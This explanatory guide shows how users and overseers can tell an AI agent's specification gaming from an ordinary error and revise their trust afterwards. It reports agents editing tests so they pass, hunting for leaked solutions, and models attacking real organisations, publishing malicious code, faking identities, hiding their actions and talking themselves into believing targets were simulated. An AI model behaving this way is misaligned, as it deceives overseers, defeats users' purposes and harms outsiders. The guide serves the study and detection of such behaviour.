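# How to revise trust in an AI system after it games its instructions

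## Two ways an AI system fails its user, and what trust means here

Specification gaming occurs when an AI system follows the wording of an instruction, or scores well on the measure attached to it, in a way that defeats the person's purpose. In an ordinary error, by contrast, the system tries to do what the person asked and fails. People who use or supervise AI systems encounter both, often on the same kind of task, and the two are different reasons to trust the system less.

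Suppose a user has a program that calculates delivery dates. It comes with forty automated tests, each of which runs the program on an input and compares the result with the expected one. Three of the tests fail. The user tells a coding agent, an AI model that can read files, edit them and run commands by itself, to make all tests pass.

In one version, the agent finds the function that counts working days, misunderstands how public holidays work, and writes a fix. All forty tests pass, but the fix is wrong for holidays that fall on a weekend, which no test covers. The agent reports in good faith that it has repaired the fault. In the other version, the agent tries two fixes that don't work, then opens the test file and changes the three expected dates to whatever the broken program produces. It reports that all tests pass, which is true. In both versions, the user sees forty green ticks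 and the program will keep sending out some wrong dates.

### Gaming and capability failure

The faulty fix is a capability failure, because the agent pursued the intended task but lacked the skill or knowledge to do it. The edited tests are an example of specification gaming, or gaming for short. Gaming a training reward or a test score is usually called reward hacking, though people use the term loosely. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note that some writers reserve "reward hacking" for gaming during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation. They count an action as gaming if it scores highly and the model's developers or users did not intend it. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, gives a shorter definition, "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent".

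Both definitions need some care with the delivery dates, because nobody intended the faulty fix either, and it too passed every test. The two cases differ in how the agents got the tests to pass. *The Verification Horizon* (Wang et al., 2026) makes this distinction, treating bad code that passes an incomplete set of tests as an ordinary false positive. Reward hacking, on its account, also involves a process that is incompatible with legitimate engineering, such as modifying the tests or looking up the original solution in leaked records. The user wanted the code repaired, and only the first agent got its result by trying to repair it.

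A measure based on results alone will blur this distinction. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a "reward hacking gap", Δ = s_val − s_test, as the pass rate on the tests an agent works against minus the pass rate on held-back tests. If both versions of the delivery program show 100% on the user's screen and pass 70% of some held-back tests, the gap is 0.30 for each. That is a good warning that the ticks mean less than they seem to, but it does not identify the agent that tampered with them.

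Gaming also occurs outside coding tasks. In one task built by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model had to summarise several articles, one of which was an empty file. The model had information that the grading program checked only for an answer in the right format, and some models invented a summary. In another task, a model short of its sales quota on the last day of the quarter could reach it by logging a sale that did not qualify. We can identify gaming without knowing what the model intended. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules, and applies the label without necessarily implying an intent to deceive.

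### Why training on a score produces it

Developers train many current models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. The score is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings as a stand-in for helpful conversation and passing tests as a stand-in for working code. If an agent edits a test during training and the scoring program does not detect it, training reinforces the edit as much as it would a real repair. The problem is older than language models. A well-known early agent, trained on a boat-racing game, drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race.

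Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. In their definition, P(π) is the average score earned by a way of behaving, π, and V(π) is its average value by the true objective. The score is "unhackable" if P(π₂) > P(π₁) always implies V(π₂) ≥ V(π₁), so that raising the score never makes things worse. They show that measuring fewer things or ignoring fine distinctions usually does not produce such a score. A count of passing tests is hackable, because editing the three failing tests raises the count from 37 to 40 but leaves the user worse off, with the same wrong dates and no failing test to warn of them.

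The best evidence that training has this effect in practice comes from before-and-after comparisons. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, in which the second model was produced by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed more in every pair, with relative increases between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on other tasks, which fits with how much of the training consisted of coding problems. Part of the rise may be due to greater competence, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough into the harder tasks to game them.

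Task difficulty also matters. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave a group of coding models twenty hard repair tasks from large public projects, after removing every trace of the real solutions from the machine. Nearly all the models searched for the solutions anyway, first in the project's history, then in the raw storage beneath it, then across the whole disk. They typically tried to solve the task themselves first and started searching when they got stuck. Gui interprets the searching as a shortcut the models learned in training environments where the answer had leaked. That is plausible, though records of the models' behaviour cannot establish its origin. The records do show that the two kinds of failure often occur in the same run, so an incident of gaming is frequently also evidence about the limits of a system's ability.

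Gaming rates now vary widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in the tests behind Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while those running on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

### Trust, reliance and the two kinds of violation

Trust is the expectation that a system will do what its user wants when nobody checks it. Reliance is acting on the system's output, or letting it act, with or without trust. If a coding agent edits the tests, its user can keep using it the next day by locking the test file and reading every change. She then relies on the agent without trusting it, but the checking takes her time.

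Research on organisations draws a similar distinction. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on an expectation about what that party will do and regardless of whether one can monitor or control it. They distinguish trust from cooperation, since an employee may work smoothly with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. They also distinguish it from predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees won't trust him enough to bring him bad news. An agent that edited the tests whenever it got stuck would be predictable in the same way. Knowing this would help the user decide what to lock, but it would give her no reason to let the agent work unsupervised.

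Kox (2025), in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, calls trust calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is. People who trust a system too much accept risks they would otherwise have watched for, as in the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car whose backup operator had been streaming a television show. People who trust too little waste effort on monitoring, or switch off a system that would have helped them. After an incident, the right level of trust may be lower than before and may stay lower.

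Mayer and colleagues trace trustworthiness to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so someone trusted with technical analysis may be the wrong person to call an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which a party wants to do good to the person who trusts it, apart from any profit to itself, as a mentor does for a protégé. Integrity means keeping to a set of principles that the person doing the trusting finds acceptable. Someone who pursued profit above all else would be keeping to a principle, but would lack integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejected that principle. Much the same could be true of an agent that pursued passing tests above all else. These three qualities can vary independently, each by degrees, and a shortage of any one can undermine trust.

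The two kinds of violation correspond to ability and integrity. A breach of trust is a competence-based violation if the injured party attributes it to a lack of ability, and an integrity-based violation if she attributes it to an unwillingness to follow principles she accepts. The faulty holiday fix falls under competence and the edited tests under integrity, although researchers dispute whether the word "integrity" can apply to a machine. Benevolence is barely relevant here, since neither version of the story reveals much about how the agent is disposed towards this particular user.

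A mistake about holidays gives the user reason to doubt how the agent handles dates, and perhaps similar calculations. If the agent edited the tests, she has reason to doubt its passing test results, including those from earlier jobs, and these results were most of her reason for trusting it.

Both definitions depend on attribution, which means judging whether ability, disposition, the instructions, or the circumstances caused a failure. People can get this wrong. A user who finds the holiday bug a month later may suspect that the agent cut a corner on purpose. A user who finds the changed test file may think the agent honestly believed the old dates were mistakes. In some projects they would have been, and changing them would have been the correct fix.

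In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues similarly distinguish between a robot's errors of assessment, such as in detecting a threat, and its choices, such as between a faster route and a safer one. Kox observes that studies of trust repair with robots and AI have dealt mainly with errors and technical failures, so their results may not apply well to a system that gamed its instructions.

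### Who can see what after a failure

The user gives the system tasks and sees mainly its outputs. An overseer can inspect the system's records, test it and restrict it. The overseer may be a developer's safety team, an outside evaluator or a company that deploys the agent. The developer is the company that trains the model, and so can also change it. The roles overlap, since a programmer who reads her agent's full log acts as her own overseer.

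After the edited tests, the user has the agent's closing message, the ticks and the changed files. She could discover the edit by looking, because the test file would be among the changed files. Looking is not always enough, though. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is only limited reassurance, because the catalogue cannot include incidents that nobody caught.

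An overseer with the logs can read every command in order, and often the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. The two versions of the delivery-date story look quite different in those records, but the place where they differ can be hard to find. HackBench, a benchmark from Meta, consists of 169 logs of research agents. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, reports that the logs average 264 commands each, with a median of one command that cheats. The model that best identified the cheating commands scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, a measure that falls both when a detector misses cheating and when it flags legitimate commands. The researchers had planted the cheating in 128 of the logs, so the score for naturally occurring cases could differ. The chain of thought may not help. AISI lacked full access to it for two OpenAI models, and the models whose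 reasoning it could read often did not mention the cheating there.

The developer can see the most, including the training rewards, the model's complete reasoning and its behaviour across many customers, but it can still miss problems. Rogero recounts that OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal systems for over two months before a crash alerted anyone to it. Outsiders depend on what developers choose to publish. Of METR's 44 incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's own reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post, which probably reflects how much each company discloses more than how its models behave. METR adds that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

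A user or overseer who learns of an incident has several decisions to make, each of which depends on the one before. The first is whether the system gamed the task or merely failed at it. The second is how far a single incident should lower trust, and whether it should also lower trust in the system on other tasks, in other copies of the same model and in later versions. By then there will usually be repair signals to weigh, meaning anything said or done after the failure to restore trust. The model may have apologised, denied the act or confessed to it, and the developer may have published an explanation or announced a fix. Experiments with people, robots and chatbots offer some evidence of how such signals affect trust, and less certain guidance on how much they should. The last decision is what to hand back to the system, in what order, and how much checked work to require before each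 step.

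## How to tell gaming from a plain error

Ability, disposition, the instructions and the circumstances could each explain the edited test file in the delivery-date example. The agent may have been unable to find the fault. It may have a disposition, meaning a tendency it carries from one task to the next, to edit tests whenever that is quicker than repairing the fault. It may have taken "make all tests pass" literally. Or it may have relied on an old, incorrect comment in the test file that the expected dates needed updating.

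These causes often combine, but the user needs to tell them apart, because rewording the instruction or deleting the comment will do little to change a habit.

### Five questions

An overseer, or a user with enough access, can work through the possible causes by asking:

1. Could the system have done the task properly?
2. Did it show that it understood the purpose?
3. Did it act against that understanding?
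4. Did it hide or misdescribe what it did?
5. Would it have stopped if the evidence or the permission had been clearer?

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because there is little point in asking whether an agent acted against a purpose it never understood, and finding out what would have stopped the agent usually takes experiments.

The user can test whether the agent could have repaired the delivery program by giving it the task again with the test file locked. If it now finds the fault, it probably had the ability all along. If it fails, the difficulty explains why it looked for another route, but an agent that is stuck can normally say so. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes an exception in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible. It tried to abort, but the abort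 command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during a run in which it also broke into an outsider's machine.

An impossible task may explain only part of what an agent did, even when it seems to explain everything. In July 2026 AISI ran a security exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took action against real people or organisations outside the exercise. In a number of runs, faulty prompts had led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But AISI's *Incident Report* notes that an agent also took such action in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

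The agent's messages or chain of thought may show that it understood the purpose. For instance, it may have written that the expected dates looked right and the fault must be in the program. If it wrote nothing like that, an overseer can show the request to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether changing the expected dates would give the user what she wants. If the copy answers no, the model can recognise the purpose, though it may not have done so while it was working. If the copy answers yes, the instruction is more likely to be at fault.

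A remark that the dates were correct is much stronger evidence that the agent acted against its understanding if it comes before the edit than if it comes afterwards, when the agent may have just discovered its mistake. The reasoning may also contain an argument that the action is allowed. Anthropic searched the training records of five models for episodes in which the model recognised a constraint, reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion and then violated the constraint. An automated classifier flagged between 1.7% and 4.1% of episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. For Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, the reasoning in 42% of the flagged episodes amounted to "the tests won't check this", and in another 13% it amounted to finding a loophole.

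Concealment is strong evidence of gaming, because an agent that alters its account of an action has in some way distinguished what it did from what others would accept. When someone publicly challenged a malicious code change in the AISI incident, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the same agent had created fake identities to win approval for the code, and that Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty". The absence of concealment is much weaker evidence of a plain error. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in the incidents from its own tests and still judged the behaviour misaligned. An agent's inaccurate report of its actions can also be an honest error, like a mistake in any other part of its output.

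To find out what would have stopped the agent, the overseer has to run the task again with something changed, such as telling the agent that the expected dates in the test file are correct. If the agent then leaves the file alone, the instruction or the circumstances played a large part in the original edit. If it edits the file anyway, they can't be the main explanation.

### Whether "integrity" fits a machine

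If the agent acted against a purpose it understood, the violation looks like one of integrity. But integrity depends on willingness to keep to principles, and it is unclear whether a language model is willing or unwilling to do anything. Its statements about what it believes may just continue the preceding text without reflecting any real belief. Anthropic reports that even its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and about how much weight to give a model's account of its reasoning.

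On a functional definition, a system commits an integrity-based violation if it represented the purpose of its instructions and acted against it. "Represented" means that the system had the information in a form it could use. One can test this by asking the system what the purpose is and checking whether it answers correctly. The definition applies whether or not the system intended or felt anything.

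That is enough to predict what the agent will do, which is what trust requires. If the agent edited the tests because it didn't know the expected dates were right, telling it they are right should change what it does. If it had that information and edited the tests anyway, telling it again should make little difference, and the user should expect more edited tests wherever editing them is easier than fixing the code.

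One weakness of the functional reading is that it doesn't separate disregard from carelessness. Someone may know that the library closes on Mondays but forget and walk there on a Monday. A reminder would have kept her at home, but it wouldn't have stopped someone who meant to climb in through a window. It is therefore worth testing whether reminders work on the system, as experiments on Anthropic's models did.

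### Anthropic's two accounts of the same incidents

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic gave two different explanations of why its models had attacked real computer systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The prompts also didn't limit where the models could look. In six runs, three models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

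Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it from there. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, attacked outsiders' systems after its assigned target had shut down.

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) Anthropic reasoned that the models had been misled. They had false information about the internet, security exercises often include realistic details, and the models had written that they believed the systems they found were part of a simulation.

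Some facts in the July account already fitted this explanation badly. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then talked itself out of this concern, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which was the correct year. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped on its own when it realised its target was real.

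On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed. It now attributed the incidents to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and "recklessness", a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. It still found no sign that any model had pursued a goal beyond the assigned task.

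### How rerunning the transcripts changed the verdict

Much of the new evidence came from resampling. The researchers cut the record of a run at a chosen point, edited what the model had seen so far, and let it continue many times. A second model graded whether the first still took the action being studied. The researchers then compared the edited and unedited versions to see which information affected the model's behaviour. The table gives the main results from Anthropic, which measured "going ahead" somewhat differently for each model, so the figures are best compared within a model.

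| Model | Change to the record | Reruns in which the model went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Internal research model | None | 94.5% |
| Internal research model | Made the real company look fictional | 100% |
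| Internal research model | Opened its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | about 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | about 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner stating that access was not permitted | about 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

With the added signs that the target was real, the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead just as often. This is hard to reconcile with the July explanation, because if the model had attacked because it wrongly believed the target wasn't real, weakening that belief should have made it attack less often.

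The model could also read the evidence correctly. Anthropic showed each result from the original run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said this for about 1% of its actions. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity gave some hints that its statements about a simulation did not fully match its internal state, but Anthropic considers these hints inconclusive.

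Reminders helped briefly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the researchers inserted a message directly before its next action limiting the task to the systems it named. If the model had taken three turns since the message, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. It looks more like carelessness than settled disregard, but that offers users little reassurance when the behavior can return within three turns.

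To its credit, the research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and it usually acted in line with its conclusion. But the conclusion was biased. The model counted 31% of what it found as signs of a real system, while a separate copy counted 66%. Anthropic had found the model's decision to stop encouraging in July, but that decision was partly luck, since the model stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. Circumstances clearly contributed too. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty if the environment failed, it always gave up within four turns of losing its original target.

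Opus 4.7, by contrast, accepted that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. More proof that the company was real therefore didn't change the model's behaviour, but clearly refusing it permission did. The model questioned who owned the system, or whether it was authorised, in just 1.5% of reruns. Better instructions would probably have prevented this incident, but an agent that attacks a real company without checking whether it has permission is still reckless.

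All these results come from reruns that started partway through a run, so some of the misbehaviour may be the model continuing what the record showed it had already done. In the longer reruns, simulated responses also replaced the real systems. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions, and the diagnosis relies mainly on those.

### AISI's replay of its own incident

AISI has run a similar experiment on the July incident described above. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious run, the agent used the fake identities to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept its malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Unlike in Anthropic's incidents, AISI had deliberately given the models internet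 access. Mythos 5 still referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the run from just before the model submitted the code. A long-running agent periodically replaces the history of its work with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary. They removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that the attack would affect real people. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. A simulator with no internet connection supplied the results of the model's commands. Separately, they asked the model direct questions, such as whether the attack would harm a real person.

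When the summary included about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still went on attacking in every run. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Facts about the harm therefore had no visible effect on the model's behaviour, but an explicit prohibition usually stopped it from attacking.

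Six of the seven models in this comparison sometimes attacked in conditions where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

The team also collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be an AI agent, but many human programmers keep such a file. Another was that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes the point in dispute. Every one of the 15 kinds favoured carrying on. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models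 did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. As its attack went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated, although a grading model found that the new evidence pointed the other way in 18 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model probably engages in a form of "motivated reasoning".

This is close to the functional reading, in which the system gives the right answer when questioned and acts against it when working. But models reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In many of the other attacks, the model may not have weighed the harm at all.

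A good outcome can also be misleading. In another 100 invented scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, but its reasoning for holding back mostly concerned practical obstacles. When Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did not complete an attack, they also cited obstacles more than harm or scope. All three might therefore behave worse where the attack is easier.

### Excuses that appeal to simulation

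Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model claims in its reasoning that nothing is real. In the 2026 incidents, models made this claim when it was false. OpenAI has also reported the claim in ordinary work, in 0.76% of its internal use of a model.

If a model breaks the rules of a test and says it is in a simulation, the behaviour still isn't an ordinary error, because the rules of an exercise apply inside the exercise. The model is usually right, since most tests are simulations. But a correct remark makes it harder to predict how the model will behave elsewhere, because it may act differently when the stakes are real. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis of the replay because it so often identified the simulation.

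Overseers should also be careful about reading a model's reasoning before judging its actions. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when given the model's reasoning, and about 50% when given only the actions and their results. The opposite happened with the research model, where the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not itself written about the harm. It seems sensible to judge the actions alone, then judge them again alongside the reasoning, and examine closely any case where the two verdicts differ.

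### Why Mythos 5 acted as it did

Neither organisation has established the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured reasoning towards whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supports it. Their case is indirect because they had no access to the details of the training. Anthropic did have access and found milder forms of biased reasoning throughout training. These did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding them. The company also notes that many of its training tasks really are simulations, which may have taught its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure.

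One of Anthropic's decisions probably made the problem worse. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one practised on tasks designed to teach limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the other version because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the practice made the model lazy. The company now regards leaving the practice out as a mistake. In a later comparison, the released model averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, while a version trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged about 2.8.

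### What a user without logs can do

A user who sees only outputs can't resample a transcript, but she can do rougher versions of the same checks. Her best first step is to examine the program, document or record the agent produced, because it gives her facts to compare with anything the agent tells her later. For the delivery program, she would look at the list of changed files, open the test file if it is on the list, and work out a few dates by hand, including one for a holiday that falls on a weekend. For a summary of several articles, she would open the sources and might find that one is empty.

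Next she can ask the agent which files it changed and how it got each of the three failing tests to pass. Specific questions are better here than general ones, since Anthropic found that its models often answered "What's going on?" differently from a pointed question about the same situation. The useful parts of the answer are the ones she can check. If the agent leaves out the test file, which she already knows it changed, that is evidence that it is misdescribing its work. If it says it changed the dates because of a comment in the file, she can check whether the comment exists.

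Finally, she can close the loophole by restoring the original tests and locking the file, then repeat the task in a new session. An agent that now repairs the program very likely could have done so before. One that reports that it cannot find the fault has shown a limit of its ability and that it can admit to one. If the agent looks for a way around the lock, badly written instructions no longer plausibly explain its behavior.

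To find out whether the wording was at fault, she needs to repeat the task with the file editable again and an explicit request to repair the program and leave the tests unchanged. She should do this on a copy of the project, and more than once if she can, because one good result may be luck, as the research model's decision to stop may have been.

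## How much one incident should lower trust

Once the user has decided whether the delivery-date agent made an error or gamed the tests by editing them, she has to decide how much less to trust it on the next job. One error should barely lower her trust, but one case of gaming may have to lower it a lot. Two short calculations show why, using illustrative numbers that a real user would replace with her own.

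### After an ordinary error

Suppose the agent's record so far is worth 98 successes and 2 failures. Statisticians write this as a Beta(98, 2) estimate, which is a spread of plausible success rates with an average of 98%. The expected failure rate is the number of failures divided by the total:

2 / (98 + 2) = 2%

The faulty holiday fix adds one failure:

3 / (98 + 3) ≈ 3%

She should now expect about one more failure in every hundred jobs. One failure raises the estimate more when the record is shorter. If ten of those jobs involved dates and one had failed, the new failure would raise the expected failure rate for dates from 1/10 to 2/11, or from 10% to about 18%. She therefore has good reason to check dates more closely, but can trust the agent almost as much as before with everything else.

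### After gaming

The user can't simply add the edited tests to that count, because she never looked for gaming in the earlier jobs. Instead she can compare two hypotheses. Either the agent is disposed to game weakly checked tasks, where a shortcut would pass the check, or it is honest and never games them. She needs three numbers:

- a prior, meaning the probability she gave to the first hypothesis before the incident: 5%
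- how often a disposed agent games such a task: 30%
- how often a reviewer wrongly labels an honest run as gaming: 0.5%

Before the incident, she should have expected gaming on 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5% of these tasks.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. Let D stand for "the agent is disposed to game", H for "the agent is honest" and F for "a reviewer finds gaming". P(D | F) is the probability of D given F:

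P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / [P(F | D) × P(D) + P(F | H) × P(H)]

The steps are:

1. The agent is disposed to game, and the reviewer finds gaming: 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015.
2. The agent is honest, and the reviewer mislabels its run: 0.005 × 0.95 = 0.00475.
3. The reviewer reports gaming for either reason: 0.015 + 0.00475 = 0.01975.
4. The agent is disposed to game, given the report: 0.015 / 0.01975 ≈ 76%.
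5. Expected gaming on the next weakly checked task: 0.76 × 0.30 ≈ 23%.

It may help to imagine 10,000 agents doing one task each. Of the 500 that are disposed to game, 150 do so and the reviewers catch them. Of the 9,500 honest ones, reviewers wrongly accuse about 48. So about 150 of the 198 accusations are correct, which is again 76%. (This assumes that reviewers catch every case. If they caught only half, the figure would be about 61%.)

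The same calculation is quicker with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. Here it is 0.30 / 0.005 = 60. The prior odds were 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying them by 60 gives 60 to 19, a little over 3 to 1.

The contrast with the ordinary error comes partly from the choice of method. If reviewers had inspected 100 earlier jobs for gaming and found it in two, a third case would raise the expected rate from 2% to about 3%, just as the holiday mistake did. An ordinary error can also justify a large drop in trust if it suggests that the agent can't do a whole class of task. Gaming usually calls for the larger change because users seldom have a record of jobs inspected for it. They are still unsure what kind of agent they have, and one finding can resolve much of that uncertainty.

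### How the result depends on the assumptions

The table repeats the calculation with a different prior or mislabelling rate, still assuming that an agent disposed to gaming does so 30% of the time.

| Prior | Mislabelling rate | Probability that the agent is disposed to game, after one finding | Expected gaming, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 76% | 1.5% → 23% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 99.8% | 27% → 30% |
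| 5% | 5% | 24% | 1.5% → 7% |
| 5% | 11% | 13% | 1.5% → 4% |
| 5% | 30% | 5% | 1.5% → 1.5% |

With a 90% prior, the finding should change almost nothing, because someone who already expected gaming on 27% of weakly checked tasks has seen what she expected. If she left the test file unlocked despite expecting this, she may still have reason to change her behaviour, but that reason is something she knew before the incident.

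Published gaming rates can help set the prior, which should differ a lot between models. Gray Swan's tracker runs each of its 25 scenarios five times. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. The 1.5% in the worked example lies between Fable 5.2's rate and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%. A user of Grok 4.7 should expect gaming about half the time on tasks like these, so they learn little from one more case. In AISI's cybersecurity tests of five models, the share of runs with a cheating attempt ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%, according to 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026). The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gives agents tools and chances to misuse them, found rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

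Many of these tests are designed to elicit gaming, so they may overstate how often it happens in ordinary work. Other published rates are too low because the auditors didn't look hard enough. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) notes that earlier audits of one cybersecurity benchmark found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. His own audit of 22 models found it in 37.1% of passing runs.

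The mislabelling rate matters just as much. If it is 5% instead of 0.5%, the likelihood ratio falls from 60 to 6, and the agent is probably honest after all. At 30%, a reviewer is as likely to accuse an honest agent as an agent disposed to gaming is to game, so the accusation is not evidence of that disposition. An hour spent confirming that the agent gamed its instructions can therefore change the answer more than any later argument about how strict to be.

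A reviewer can achieve a low mislabelling rate when problems are clear. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems with editable tests, had language models judge the solutions, and checked the judgements by hand. On clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm in 290 runs, or about 0.3%. On ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected some answers that the instructions allowed, it raised two in 18, or 11%. The rate among honest runs was higher, because several of those 18 runs did involve gaming. Gabor and colleagues considered most of GPT-5's mistakes on ambiguous problems to be close calls.

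People also disagree about whether a given run was gamed. For *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), two team members independently labelled 39 runs that had passed their tests. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 cases, and the same person was harsher in all five disagreements. Some of the difficulty is in deciding where to draw the line. Gui, for example, counts it as honest work when an agent lists a project's whole history with a routine command, even if the list includes the later fix, but a stricter reviewer might well call that gaming.

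### Why earlier passes lose value

The finding also casts doubt on the 98 successes, most of which the same tests certified.

An ordinary error does not have this effect, because the agent did not choose it for being hard to catch. Tests miss some errors, as they missed the weekend holidays, but if they catch half, the two recorded failures mean there were about four, and the record is still roughly right. An agent that games a task, by contrast, exploits whatever the check does not cover, so nearly every case of gaming will appear in the record as a success.

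On the earlier numbers, the user should now suspect gaming behind about 23% of the 98 passes, or roughly 22 of them. This is an average over two possibilities, about 29 if the agent is disposed to game and none if it is honest. Her estimate of the agent's ability depends on how she treats the 22. If she discards them, she has 76 successes and 2 failures, and the expected failure rate is still only 2.6%. If she counts them as failures, it is 24%.

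METR (2026) faced the same choice when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded the cheating runs, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

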